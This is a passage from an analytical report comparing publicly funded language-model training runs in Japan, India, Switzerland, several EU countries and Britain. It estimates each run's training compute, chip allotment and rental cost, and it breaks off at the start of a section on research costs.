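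Other Japanese developers build on foreign weights. Rakuten, the online retailer, made its first language model from Mistral 7B. Rakuten AI 3.0, announced in December 2025, has about 700 billion parameters. Rakuten credits the open-source community with part of the work, so the model's size alone is poor evidence of a large Japanese training run. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, released the 30-billion-parameter Namazu Small in November 2026. Sakana started from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and did the later training itself, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Sakana AI's 30-billion-parameter "Namazu Small"* (2026).

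The Swallow project, described in Institute of Science Tokyo's *Research and development of cutting-edge AI models*, used public computing to continue pre-training OpenAI's gpt-oss models on 400 billion tokens. The larger model has about 5 billion active parameters, so the Japanese share of its training was around 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of what LLM-jp used for its 8-billion-parameter model.

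### How the state pays

Japan's industry ministry launched its main subsidy programme, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), in February 2024. GENIAC subsidises a developer's cloud computing for one project, typically for about six months. The first round supported ten developers, including LLM-jp for its 172-billion-parameter model and Preferred Networks for PLaMo-100B. Two later rounds supported more than 40 further projects. GENIAC covered only the early part of LLM-jp's training run, and the education ministry paid for the rest.

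The other form of help is time on public machines. LLM-jp trained its first model, with 13 billion parameters, on mdx, a platform that universities share. Much of the training since then has run on ABCI, whose many users in the year to March 2026 included LLM-jp, NICT and the Swallow project.

The size of these runs is due more to sharing than to the hardware. At 35% utilisation, all of ABCI's H200s together could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two months, enough for a single run as large as Mistral's, but no user gets the whole machine for that long. Money was not a major obstacle either. LLM-jp's 33-billion-parameter run comes to about 1.9 million chip-hours, or less than €4 million at the €2 an hour assumed for Mistral. Japan got many research groups that know how to train a model, but no large model. LLM-jp publishes its methods and most of its data for the other groups to use.

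### Noetra and the trillion-parameter plan

In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others would found a company to build a domestic model with a trillion parameters, with about 1 trillion yen in state support over five years. On 30 June 2026 the industry ministry selected the company, Noetra, for the funding, worth about $6.2 billion. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, reports that Noetra will receive 387.3 billion yen in the first fiscal year and that the rest depends on its progress. The first instalment, about $2.4 billion, is nearly seven times the total budget of South Korea's competition.

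SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are the core members of Noetra, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. Preferred Networks and AIST are lending engineers, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, previously ran SB Intuitions, so the former competitors behind Sarashina and PLaMo now share a project. Tamba calls the startup a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, 2026).

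Since the first reports, the emphasis has moved from the number of parameters to physical AI, meaning models that control robots and other machines. Noetra plans to start with a language and reasoning model in the fiscal year ending in March 2027. A model that also handles images, video and sound should follow by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. Taiwan Industrial and Economic News' *44 Japanese giants form "Noetra"* (2026) presents the focus on physical AI as a way round the American and Chinese lead in general language models, since Japanese manufacturers have factory data that foreign developers lack. The choice of market is sensible, but it makes a very large training run for a language model less likely, because Noetra has to divide its money among several kinds of model.

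A trillion-parameter model would not necessarily require a large training run. If 30 to 50 billion of the parameters were active and Noetra trained on 12 to 20 trillion tokens, the run would take between 2 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. LLM-jp has already completed a run at least as large as the lower figure.

Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs in Sakai, near Osaka, which could support much larger training runs. Construction is due to begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use computing from providers in Japan, so the size of its first model depends on how many chips it can get from them and for how long.

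## What has India's subsidised computing produced?

India's government helps its AI developers mainly by renting chips for them from private cloud companies. The largest Indian training run with published figures, for Sarvam 105B, used about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a third as much as LLM-jp's largest run in Japan. In three months, the chips that the government allotted to the model's developer, Sarvam AI, could have done roughly ten times as much computation as Sarvam 105B's training used.

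### How the IndiaAI Mission works

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion, about $1.2 billion, according to *Democratising AI in India* (PIB, 2026), a briefing from the government's press office. The money pays for computing, datasets, student fellowships and laboratories. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) cites an analysis that puts computing's share at over 40%, which would be nearly $500 million.

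The state invites cloud providers to bid an hourly price for each type of chip and admits the lowest bidder for each type first. It buys few chips itself. The government's e-governance division (NeGD, 2025) lists ten bidders from the first round, including the telecoms companies Jio Platforms and Tata Communications and the data centre operator Yotta. Developers apply for chip time, and the state pays part of the bill, normally 40%.

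The lowest bid for an H100 in PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) was ₹153 an hour. The 40% subsidy reduces that to ₹92, about $1.07, the price a minister gave parliament in July 2025, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. This is less than half the €2 an hour assumed above for Mistral. The government usually advertises a lower price, ₹65, but that is the average over all the chips on offer, many of them much weaker than an H100.

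By March 2026 the mission had signed up 38,231 GPUs, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). It had also added 1,050 TPUs, another type of AI chip. These figures count the chips providers have agreed to supply; fewer are installed, and far fewer are in use. In June 2025 providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The blog veda.ng cites a later *Economic Times* report that 33,099 GPUs were committed, 12,638 assigned to users and 7,418 in use. In October 2026 the providers were looking for customers abroad, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), so Indian demand was probably still too low to use all the GPUs.

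India could not train one model on all 38,000 GPUs. They belong to 15 companies and are spread across different data centres, and a training run needs chips of the same kind with fast links between them.

### What Sarvam received

On 26 April 2025, the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. Sarvam was the first of 67 applicants to win support and got 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. That comes to about 18 million GPU-hours. In August 2026, the government told parliament that it had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That total is about half of Sarvam's allotment alone, so it presumably leaves out the companies building large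 models.

The state paid ₹987 million of the ₹2.47 billion cost of Sarvam's chips, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. That is 40% of the cost, although the article quotes a person familiar with the scheme who says developers of foundation models get a 100% subsidy. Sarvam's subsidy made up 88% of all the chip subsidies the IndiaAI Mission had paid at that point.

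Both could be true if the state gave Sarvam 40% outright and covered the rest in return for shares. The government may take 1–2% of the company through convertible instruments, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. These instruments, which turn into shares later, are linked to the subsidised computing. The unsubsidised ₹1.48 billion is about $17 million, or 1.1% of the $1.5 billion at which investors were valuing Sarvam, which is consistent with a stake of that size. The state otherwise asks for little. Developers keep the intellectual property in their models, though Sarvam had to make its models open source.

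### From Sarvam-M to Sarvam 105B

Sarvam's first release after its selection was an embarrassment. The company built Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model released in May 2025, on Mistral Small. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, pointed out that India's best-known AI start-up had released a French model with extra training on Indian data, and that only 23 people had downloaded it in two days. A week after the launch, a government announcement listed Sarvam-M among the company's achievements without mentioning Mistral.

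Sarvam addressed the criticism about foreign weights with its next two models, which have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It launched them on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi and later published the weights. Sarvam's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on chips from the IndiaAI Mission. Nvidia, whose engineers worked with Sarvam, also describes them as pre-trained from scratch.

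At the launch, Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, said there was "no data dependency" either, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). This is harder to accept, because Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* lists Nvidia's Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used, and Sarvam's release post says some of the post-training prompts came from open datasets.

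Both are mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 10.3 billion active parameters, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, its page on Hugging Face, and learned from 12 trillion tokens. The smaller has 2.4 billion active parameters and learned from 16 trillion:

6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion = 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP

6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion = 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Sarvam gave lower figures at the summit. ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* reports 9 billion active parameters for the larger model and 1 billion for the smaller, which would cut the first total by an eighth and the second by more than half. The later figures are better evidence because anyone can check them against the published weights. The smaller model's later figure, 2.4 billion, leaves out the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back, so that model's true total is probably somewhat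 above 2.3 × 10²³.

Sarvam-M may well have taken more compute to train than Sarvam 105B if Mistral's share is counted, because a dense model of Sarvam-M's size reaches Sarvam 105B's 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP after only 5.2 trillion tokens. The two newer models still perform better. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave Sarvam 105B a score of 18 and Sarvam 30B a score of 12 on its Intelligence Index, against 8 for Sarvam-M.

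In November 2026, Sarvam faced another dispute over foreign models, this time over its plan to host Chinese ones for customers. The government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and Sarvam said its commercial platform runs on GPUs bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *Dispute over Chinese models at Sarvam AI* (2026). Sarvam raised $346 million in 2026, 87% of all funding for Indian-language AI start-ups that year, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan say the questions about Sarvam are fair but put more of the blame on a policy that gives chips to a few chosen companies without building an industry around them.

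### BharatGen and the other teams

The mission has approved 20 models from 12 developers. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is the most important developer after Sarvam. Its largest language model has 17 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active, and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, according to BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking*. No Indian model has a higher published token count. BharatGen earlier trained Param-1, with 2.9 billion parameters, on 7.5 trillion tokens, according to DST, the government's science department. AIKosh, the state's model library, also lists a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 4 trillion tokens.

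| Model | Developer | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | 106 billion / 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ |
| Param2-17B | BharatGen | 17 billion / 2.4 billion | 22 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam | 32 billion / 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Param-1 | BharatGen | 2.9 billion / 2.9 billion | 7.5 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
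| Param-1-7B | BharatGen | 7 billion / – | 4 trillion | Below 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Chariot-1 | Chariot | 10.7 billion / 4 billion | – | 2.4 × 10²² per trillion tokens |

Chariot-1 came out on 26 November 2026. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) calls its developer one of the first four teams that the mission selected, but the first four were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI. Chariot is presumably Gan AI's successor, since Suvrat Bhooshan co-founded both. In 2025 Gan AI promised a model with 70 billion parameters. Chariot's largest has 10.7 billion, 4 billion of them active, according to *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026). At that size, it would have needed 31 trillion training tokens to match the compute used to train Sarvam 105B.

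Chariot's more original work was on efficiency. Its tokenizer maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, so the model can use similarities between words in different scripts. The tokenizer encodes Indian text in up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's, so the same compute covers more text, as with Motif's tokenizer in South Korea. Chariot also trained its three model sizes together, and reports that this was 62% faster than training them separately.

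The rest have released less, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Soket, which had also promised a 120-billion-parameter model, has released EKA-1. ZenteiQ has released Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B, and Avataar AI has a video generator called Varya. Gnani has launched a speech model. Gnani, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI are still working on models that officials expect within 12 to 15 months. An official told the newspaper that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not say how this was measured. The claim is hard to reconcile with Artificial Analysis' April results, in which Sarvam 105B scored 18 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, a model of similar size, scored 33.

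### Did chips, data or staff limit the runs?

If chips had been the limit, Sarvam's models would have used up most of the computing it received. Three months is 7.8 million seconds, so at the 20% utilisation that SK Telecom achieved on a similar type of model:

4,096 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.20 = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 35% utilisation, the chips could deliver 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in half the allotted time, about the same as the estimate for the first Mistral Large. The two Sarvam models together took 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 9% of that total, or 15% of what the chips could deliver in the same time at 20% utilisation. At 20%, the whole cluster would have finished both final runs in two weeks, for about $2.2 million.

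The two final runs used about a thirteenth of Sarvam's allotment over the full six months. By a similar calculation, the figure for Motif 3 is about a seventh. Sarvam used some of the rest on a 3-billion-parameter model. Its chips may also have arrived late, since providers had installed only half of the approved GPUs two months after Sarvam's selection. But even a quarter of Sarvam's chips, running for six months at 20% utilisation, would have delivered 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times what the two final runs used.

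The contrast is even greater for BharatGen. Analytics India Magazine's *BharatGen’s ‘Recipe’ for Building a Trillion Parameters Indic Model* reports that the consortium has secured ₹10 billion, about $115 million, and 13,640 GPUs. If these are H100s, they could deliver 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months at 20% utilisation, as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Training Param2 took 1.5% of that. However, 13,640 is more GPUs than the mission had assigned to all users combined in the *Economic Times* count, so BharatGen probably had far fewer when it trained Param2, and the figure is better read as a promise of future supply.

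A shortage of text did not determine the size of these training runs. Sarvam trained its smaller model on 16 trillion tokens and its larger one on 12 trillion. Using all 16 trillion for the larger model would have raised its compute by a third. Like Upstage in South Korea, Sarvam generated synthetic text to fill gaps, and much of the rest was code, mathematics and general web pages, which are plentiful. Data in Indian languages is scarce, however, and Sahdev makes a good argument, as far as quality is concerned, that the mission should spend more on collecting it because chips get cheaper every year without India's help.

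Preparing the data was a bigger problem than finding it. According to Nvidia, Sarvam's chips were often underused while slower processors cleaned terabytes of text that mixed Hindi and English. The early clusters were also unreliable during month-long pre-training runs, and standard training software worked poorly on thousands of chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making training sound hard without its products, but SK Telecom's engineers had similar trouble with slow links between servers.

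An experienced team handles these problems better, so the most likely limit is know-how. Before 2026, the largest model that Sarvam had announced as its own, Sarvam-1, had 2 billion parameters. Analytics India Magazine also lists a shortage of talent among BharatGen's main difficulties. This evidence is indirect, since neither developer has said how many of its staff can manage a large run. Part of the explanation is also that Sarvam wanted models that are cheap to serve to very large numbers of people, and the smaller one runs on a laptop. The allotted chips could also have trained a model with 37 billion active parameters, as many as LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has, on the same 12 trillion tokens, which would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

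Sarvam now says that it has shown its methods work and that it will train much larger models. In May 2026 Kumar promised a trillion-parameter model within nine months, according to The Mainstream's *Sarvam AI plans India’s first 1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Training it would take between 2 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on the assumptions used above for Noetra's planned model. Sarvam's 2025 allotment could deliver almost exactly the upper figure in three months at 20% utilisation.

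## What have Britain's and Europe's public supercomputers trained?

Switzerland has carried out the largest publicly funded training run in Europe. Training its 70-billion-parameter model, Apertus, took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as the Emirati K2-V2 and nine times as much as India's Sarvam 105B. Public projects in Germany, the Netherlands and the wider EU have each used less than a tenth of Apertus's compute. Britain has a supercomputer that could train a model of Apertus's size in under two months, but no publicly backed British run from scratch on that scale is publicly known.

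India's government rents chips from private companies. Most of the European projects instead applied for time on supercomputers that their governments had already built for scientists. These projects don't have to buy chips, but they have to share the machines with other users.

### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus from scratch with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. It is a dense model that learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages:

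6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The technical report *Apertus* (2025) gives a higher figure, 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, probably because it includes the attention computation that the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token leaves out. Training an 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus took another 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The team used Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Each GH200 combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU that has the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main run lasted about three months and took over 6 million chip-hours. That implies the chips ran at just over 30% of their peak speed on average. It also implies that the run used an average of about 2,800 chips, a quarter of the machine, although it used up to 4,096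 at times.

Alps also serves climate scientists and many other researchers, whose jobs slowed the training by competing for the same file storage. The engineers therefore moved the training data to faster disks. They also had to work around an operating system bug, first reported in 2022, that kept crashing nodes. When the Apertus project checked which websites had opted out of AI training, internet providers took the flood of requests for a possible attack. If they had blocked the centre, every other scientist there would have been cut off too. However, sharing the machine also let CSCS reassign nodes from other work when a release deadline approached.

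*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of training, which added images and audio. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.2 trillion more tokens took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing its total to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For about two weeks in the middle of the project, the Apertus team could train only at night and on weekends because another user needed the whole of Alps. Scheduling limits and failures split the main part of the 70-billion-parameter run into 101 separate jobs. Because of startup, saving and stalls, the chips processed about 30% fewer tokens per hour overall than when running smoothly. Utilisation during the smooth stretches was 20–33%, which somewhat understates the engineers' performance because a power cap on Alps keeps the chips from reaching their nominal peak.

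The project received 9 million chip-hours, of which the logged production runs for both model sizes used about 2 million. The rest went to work such as experiments, post-training and evaluation. Sarvam and Motif also used only a small part of their computing for their final runs.

### The smaller public runs

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a dense model with 22.6 billion parameters, built by a group of universities and companies led from Lisbon. The group trained it from scratch on MareNostrum 5, a European supercomputer in Barcelona, using about 4 trillion tokens covering all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The run comes to 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take about 430,000 H100 GPU-hours at 35% utilisation.

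The Dutch model GPT-NL had far fewer chips. TNO, a state-backed research organisation, trained it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs the national supercomputer, Snellius. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* puts the public budget at €13.5 million. According to de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *System Architecture Document*, the model has 26 billion parameters and processed 1.9 trillion tokens between June and December 2025:

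6 × 26 billion × 1.9 trillion = 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP

The team used 88 H100s, which implies a utilisation of about 22% over six months. The same document mentions 220 nodes of four chips each, but this is evidently a misprint for 22 nodes, because 880 chips would imply about 2%. Slides from TNO (2026) also give 88 chips.

The number of chips limited the size of the model. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues considered 7 billion parameters too few for the tasks they had in mind and more than 70 billion too demanding for their infrastructure. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same tokens would have taken about 16 months on 88 chips. Text was also scarce because the project used only data it had permission to use. In the first pass through the data, the team repeated its Dutch text nearly seven times to make it a quarter of the mix.

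Germany's Soofi S, released in July 2026, took a similar amount of compute to EuroLLM but spent it very differently. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active, and it learned from 26.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.2 billion × 26.7 trillion = 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The consortium used the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged and trained its own weights, mostly on English and German text. The federal economics ministry funded the project. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports about 253,000 hours on Nvidia B200s, which works out to some 560 trillion operations a second per chip, slightly more than SK Telecom achieved on the same chip. The consortium used up to 512 chips between 24 March and 13 May, though running all 512 without a break would have taken only three weeks.

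These models were all trained on shared scientific machines except Soofi S, which used a cluster in Munich that Deutsche Telekom runs as a commercial cloud for industry. Training EngGPT2, an Italian model, took almost as many chip-hours as Soofi S, but on A100s, which are two generations older than the chips used for Soofi S. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives its total as 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, a ninth of the figure for Soofi S.

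| Model | Country | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion / 70 billion | 15 trillion | Up to 4,096 GH200s | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| EuroLLM-22B | Several EU countries | 22.6 billion / 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | – | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Soofi S | Germany | 31.6 billion / 3.2 billion | 26.7 trillion | Up to 512 B200s | 5.1 × 10²³ |
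| GPT-NL | Netherlands | 26 billion / 26 billion | 1.9 trillion | 88 H100s | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| EngGPT2 | Italy | – | – | A100s | 5.7 × 10²² |

### Aleph Alpha's withdrawal

Germany once expected a private company to do this work. Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up founded in 2019, trained the Luminous models, and in November 2023 it announced a funding package of more than $500 million from backers including Bosch, SAP and the retail group Schwarz. Less than a year later it gave up competing to train large general models and turned to selling software that helps companies and governments run AI models, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said having a European language model was no longer enough of a business.

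Aleph Alpha needed paying customers while American companies offered better models and Meta gave its own away. Mistral faced the same problem and solved it, at least for now, by raising much more money and selling computing as well. A publicly funded consortium doesn't need paying customers, so Soofi S can count as a success if German researchers and companies use it for free. But a consortium also has no revenue to fund a larger successor, so the size of its next training run depends on the next grant.

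### What Isambard-AI could train

Britain looks better placed than any of these countries. Google DeepMind, in London, employs many of the people who train the Gemini models, but the American company Alphabet owns it and controls the models' weights. Britain also has Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 GH200s, half as many as Alps.

Since the chips are the same, the utilisation of about 30% in the first Apertus run is a fair guide to what a British team could expect. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the whole machine could perform:

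5,400 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.30 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about as much compute as the first Mistral Large is estimated to have used, and nearly twice as much as Apertus used. At 20% utilisation, the total would be 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still more than any public European training run so far.

No project gets the whole machine for 90 days. The government's Sovereign AI programme, a £500 million fund for British start-ups that launched in April 2026, offers each company up to 1 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Here is what different shares would provide:

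| Share of Isambard-AI | Chip-hours | Compute at 30% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machine for 90 days | 11.7 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| A quarter of the machine for 90 days | 2.9 million | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest start-up grant | 1 million | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Grant to the start-up Cosine | 0.5 million | 5.3 × 10²³ |

Apertus used a quarter of Alps on average. The largest start-up grant equals about 460 chips for 90 days. A company that spent it all on one final run could just about train Motif 3. If only two hours in nine went to the final runs, as in the Apertus 1.5 project, those runs would get 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than GPT-NL took to train.

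Isambard-AI could support a training run near 10²⁵ FLOP, but not while the government divides it the way it does. The government has a good reason to divide it, because demand far exceeds supply. When the programme announced in June 2026 that it would double the computing available to its start-ups, it had already received over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can supply only about 47 million chip-hours a year, even if it runs continuously and serves nobody else. Giving one company the whole machine for three months would mean turning away many other companies, along with the scientists who use it.

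### What Britain has chosen to support

Lumen Sovereign, a coding model from the London start-up Cosine, is the closest thing to a national language model under way in Britain. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the government granted the company 500,000 chip-hours in April. BT, HSBC and the defence company BAE later joined the project, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026).

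Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model, but its grant could support a training run of only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what EuroLLM-22B used and a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Unless Cosine has a lot of other computing power, it would almost certainly have to start from another developer's open weights to build a model that competes with the best at coding.

Most of the programme's other companies are not building general language models. Prima Mente is using Isambard-AI to develop a biological model for studying diseases such as Alzheimer's (NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*). In November 2026 the programme backed Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026)), and Fractile, which designs AI chips (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business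 Bank invest in British firm* (2026)).

Ineffable Intelligence, a new British laboratory, could matter more for large-scale training. It wants algorithms to learn from their own experience instead of copying what people already know. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* reports that the programme and the state-owned British Business Bank have both invested in it. Learning by trial and error can take enormous amounts of computing, but Ineffable has not published a training run that could be compared with the others here.

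These choices are defensible because a biology model or a new chip might give Britain something no other country has, whereas a British equivalent of Apertus would be a weaker version of models anyone can download. The drawback, which the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* points out, is that the public sector still relies heavily on American-owned technology. The paper gives the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 as an example of the risk.

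### Jupiter-N

Jupiter-N, released in April 2026, was a much cheaper attempt to reduce that dependence. Locai Labs, a British start-up, made it by post-training Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active (Drayson, 2026, *Jupiter-N Technical Report*). Locai wanted to teach the model Welsh, make it more familiar with British customs, and make it better at carrying out tasks on a computer.

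The training took 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight H200s. That is 74 chip-hours, or about €150 at the €2 an hour assumed for Mistral. The nine datasets contain about 712 million tokens, so the first formula gives:

6 × 12 billion × 712 million = 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Even this figure is probably too high, because Locai used LoRA, a method that skips part of the usual computation by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Training Apertus took over 100,000 times as much compute. Nvidia would have used 7.2 × 10²² FLOP for every trillion tokens of pre-training, so the British share of the finished model's training is well under a thousandth.

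Most of the work was choosing the data. Bangor University had published professional translations of Welsh laws and of debates in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, and Locai cleaned and deduplicated them. Locai added 20,000 conversations that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had translated into Welsh. Another Qwen model wrote the 1,410 examples of advice on British culture. Welsh made up only about 6% of the tokens, and 84% were examples of computer tasks from an Nvidia dataset. To preserve what the model had already learned, Locai mixed in answers from the original Nemotron and some of Nvidia's training data.

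Jupiter-N's score on a set of elementary science questions in Welsh rose from 54% to 72%, and its score on a broader test of knowledge rose from 56% to 61%. The science test has only 50 questions, so the model answered nine more correctly, and some of that gain could be luck. The broader test has 400 questions and is better evidence. Drayson acknowledges that nobody has extensively reviewed the model's Welsh, and that no human evaluation has confirmed the cultural training worked. The model did not get worse at mathematics, and it completed 53% of a set of computer tasks, up from 44%.

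Drayson argues that most countries cannot afford to pre-train a frontier model and offers this method as a template for them. Meta used 39.3 million H100-hours to train the Llama 3.1 family, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for ten months. Countries can also train models that need more compute than a nine-hour run but less than a frontier one. Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours, and Britain has enough chips for a run of that size.

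For many purposes, post-training is the better choice. Nvidia has released Nemotron's weights under a permissive licence, so a ministry can inspect and change them, and no American order could remove them from a British server. Britain would still depend on Nvidia or another foreign developer to release the next base model. If open releases stopped, Locai could keep adapting the models it already had, but those would fall further behind each year, and Locai would not have learned how to pre-train a replacement.

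## What does a large run cost, and who controls the chips?

Renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of Mistral's flagships, costs roughly $22 million at late-2026 prices. Every government discussed so far could afford that, but developers usually spend several times as much on research as on the final run. The largest American laboratories can also each use hundreds of thousands of chips or more, while national developers have trained on thousands. American companies design nearly all of these chips, and the American government decides who may buy them.

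### From operations to dollars

To price a run, divide its training compute by the work one chip does in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this method for Epoch AI. At 35% utilisation, one H100 performs:

989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds = 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 800,000 chip-hours. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so:

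800,000 hours × $2.74 = $2.2 million

Larger runs cost proportionally more:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Rental cost | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.8 million | $2.2 million | 370 |
| 10²⁵ | 8 million | $22 million | 3,700 |
| 10²⁶ | 80 million | $220 million | 37,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 800 million | $2.2 billion | 370,000 |

South Korea's Motif 3 is close to the first row. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost $1.1 billion.

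These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. At the 20% utilisation that SK Telecom achieved, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $3.9 million, and at 50%, $1.5 million. The median advertised price, $3.53, was also higher than the transaction price. Newer chips, however, do more work per dollar. At 35% utilisation and the $4 an hour assumed above for Motif, a B200 would cut the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP to $1.3 million. Eight-bit arithmetic can save as much again. The inferred frontier run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which assumes FP8, comes to about 430 million chip-hours, or $1.2 billion.

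The bottom row is also notional because nobody can rent 370,000 chips by the hour. The nearest real example is a lease described in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Three months would cost up to $3.7 billion.

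Chips normally get cheaper as they age, but H100 rental prices had risen 40% by April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause of that year's increases. A start-up in Seoul or Bengaluru that rents chips at market prices is bidding against both companies.

### The research bill

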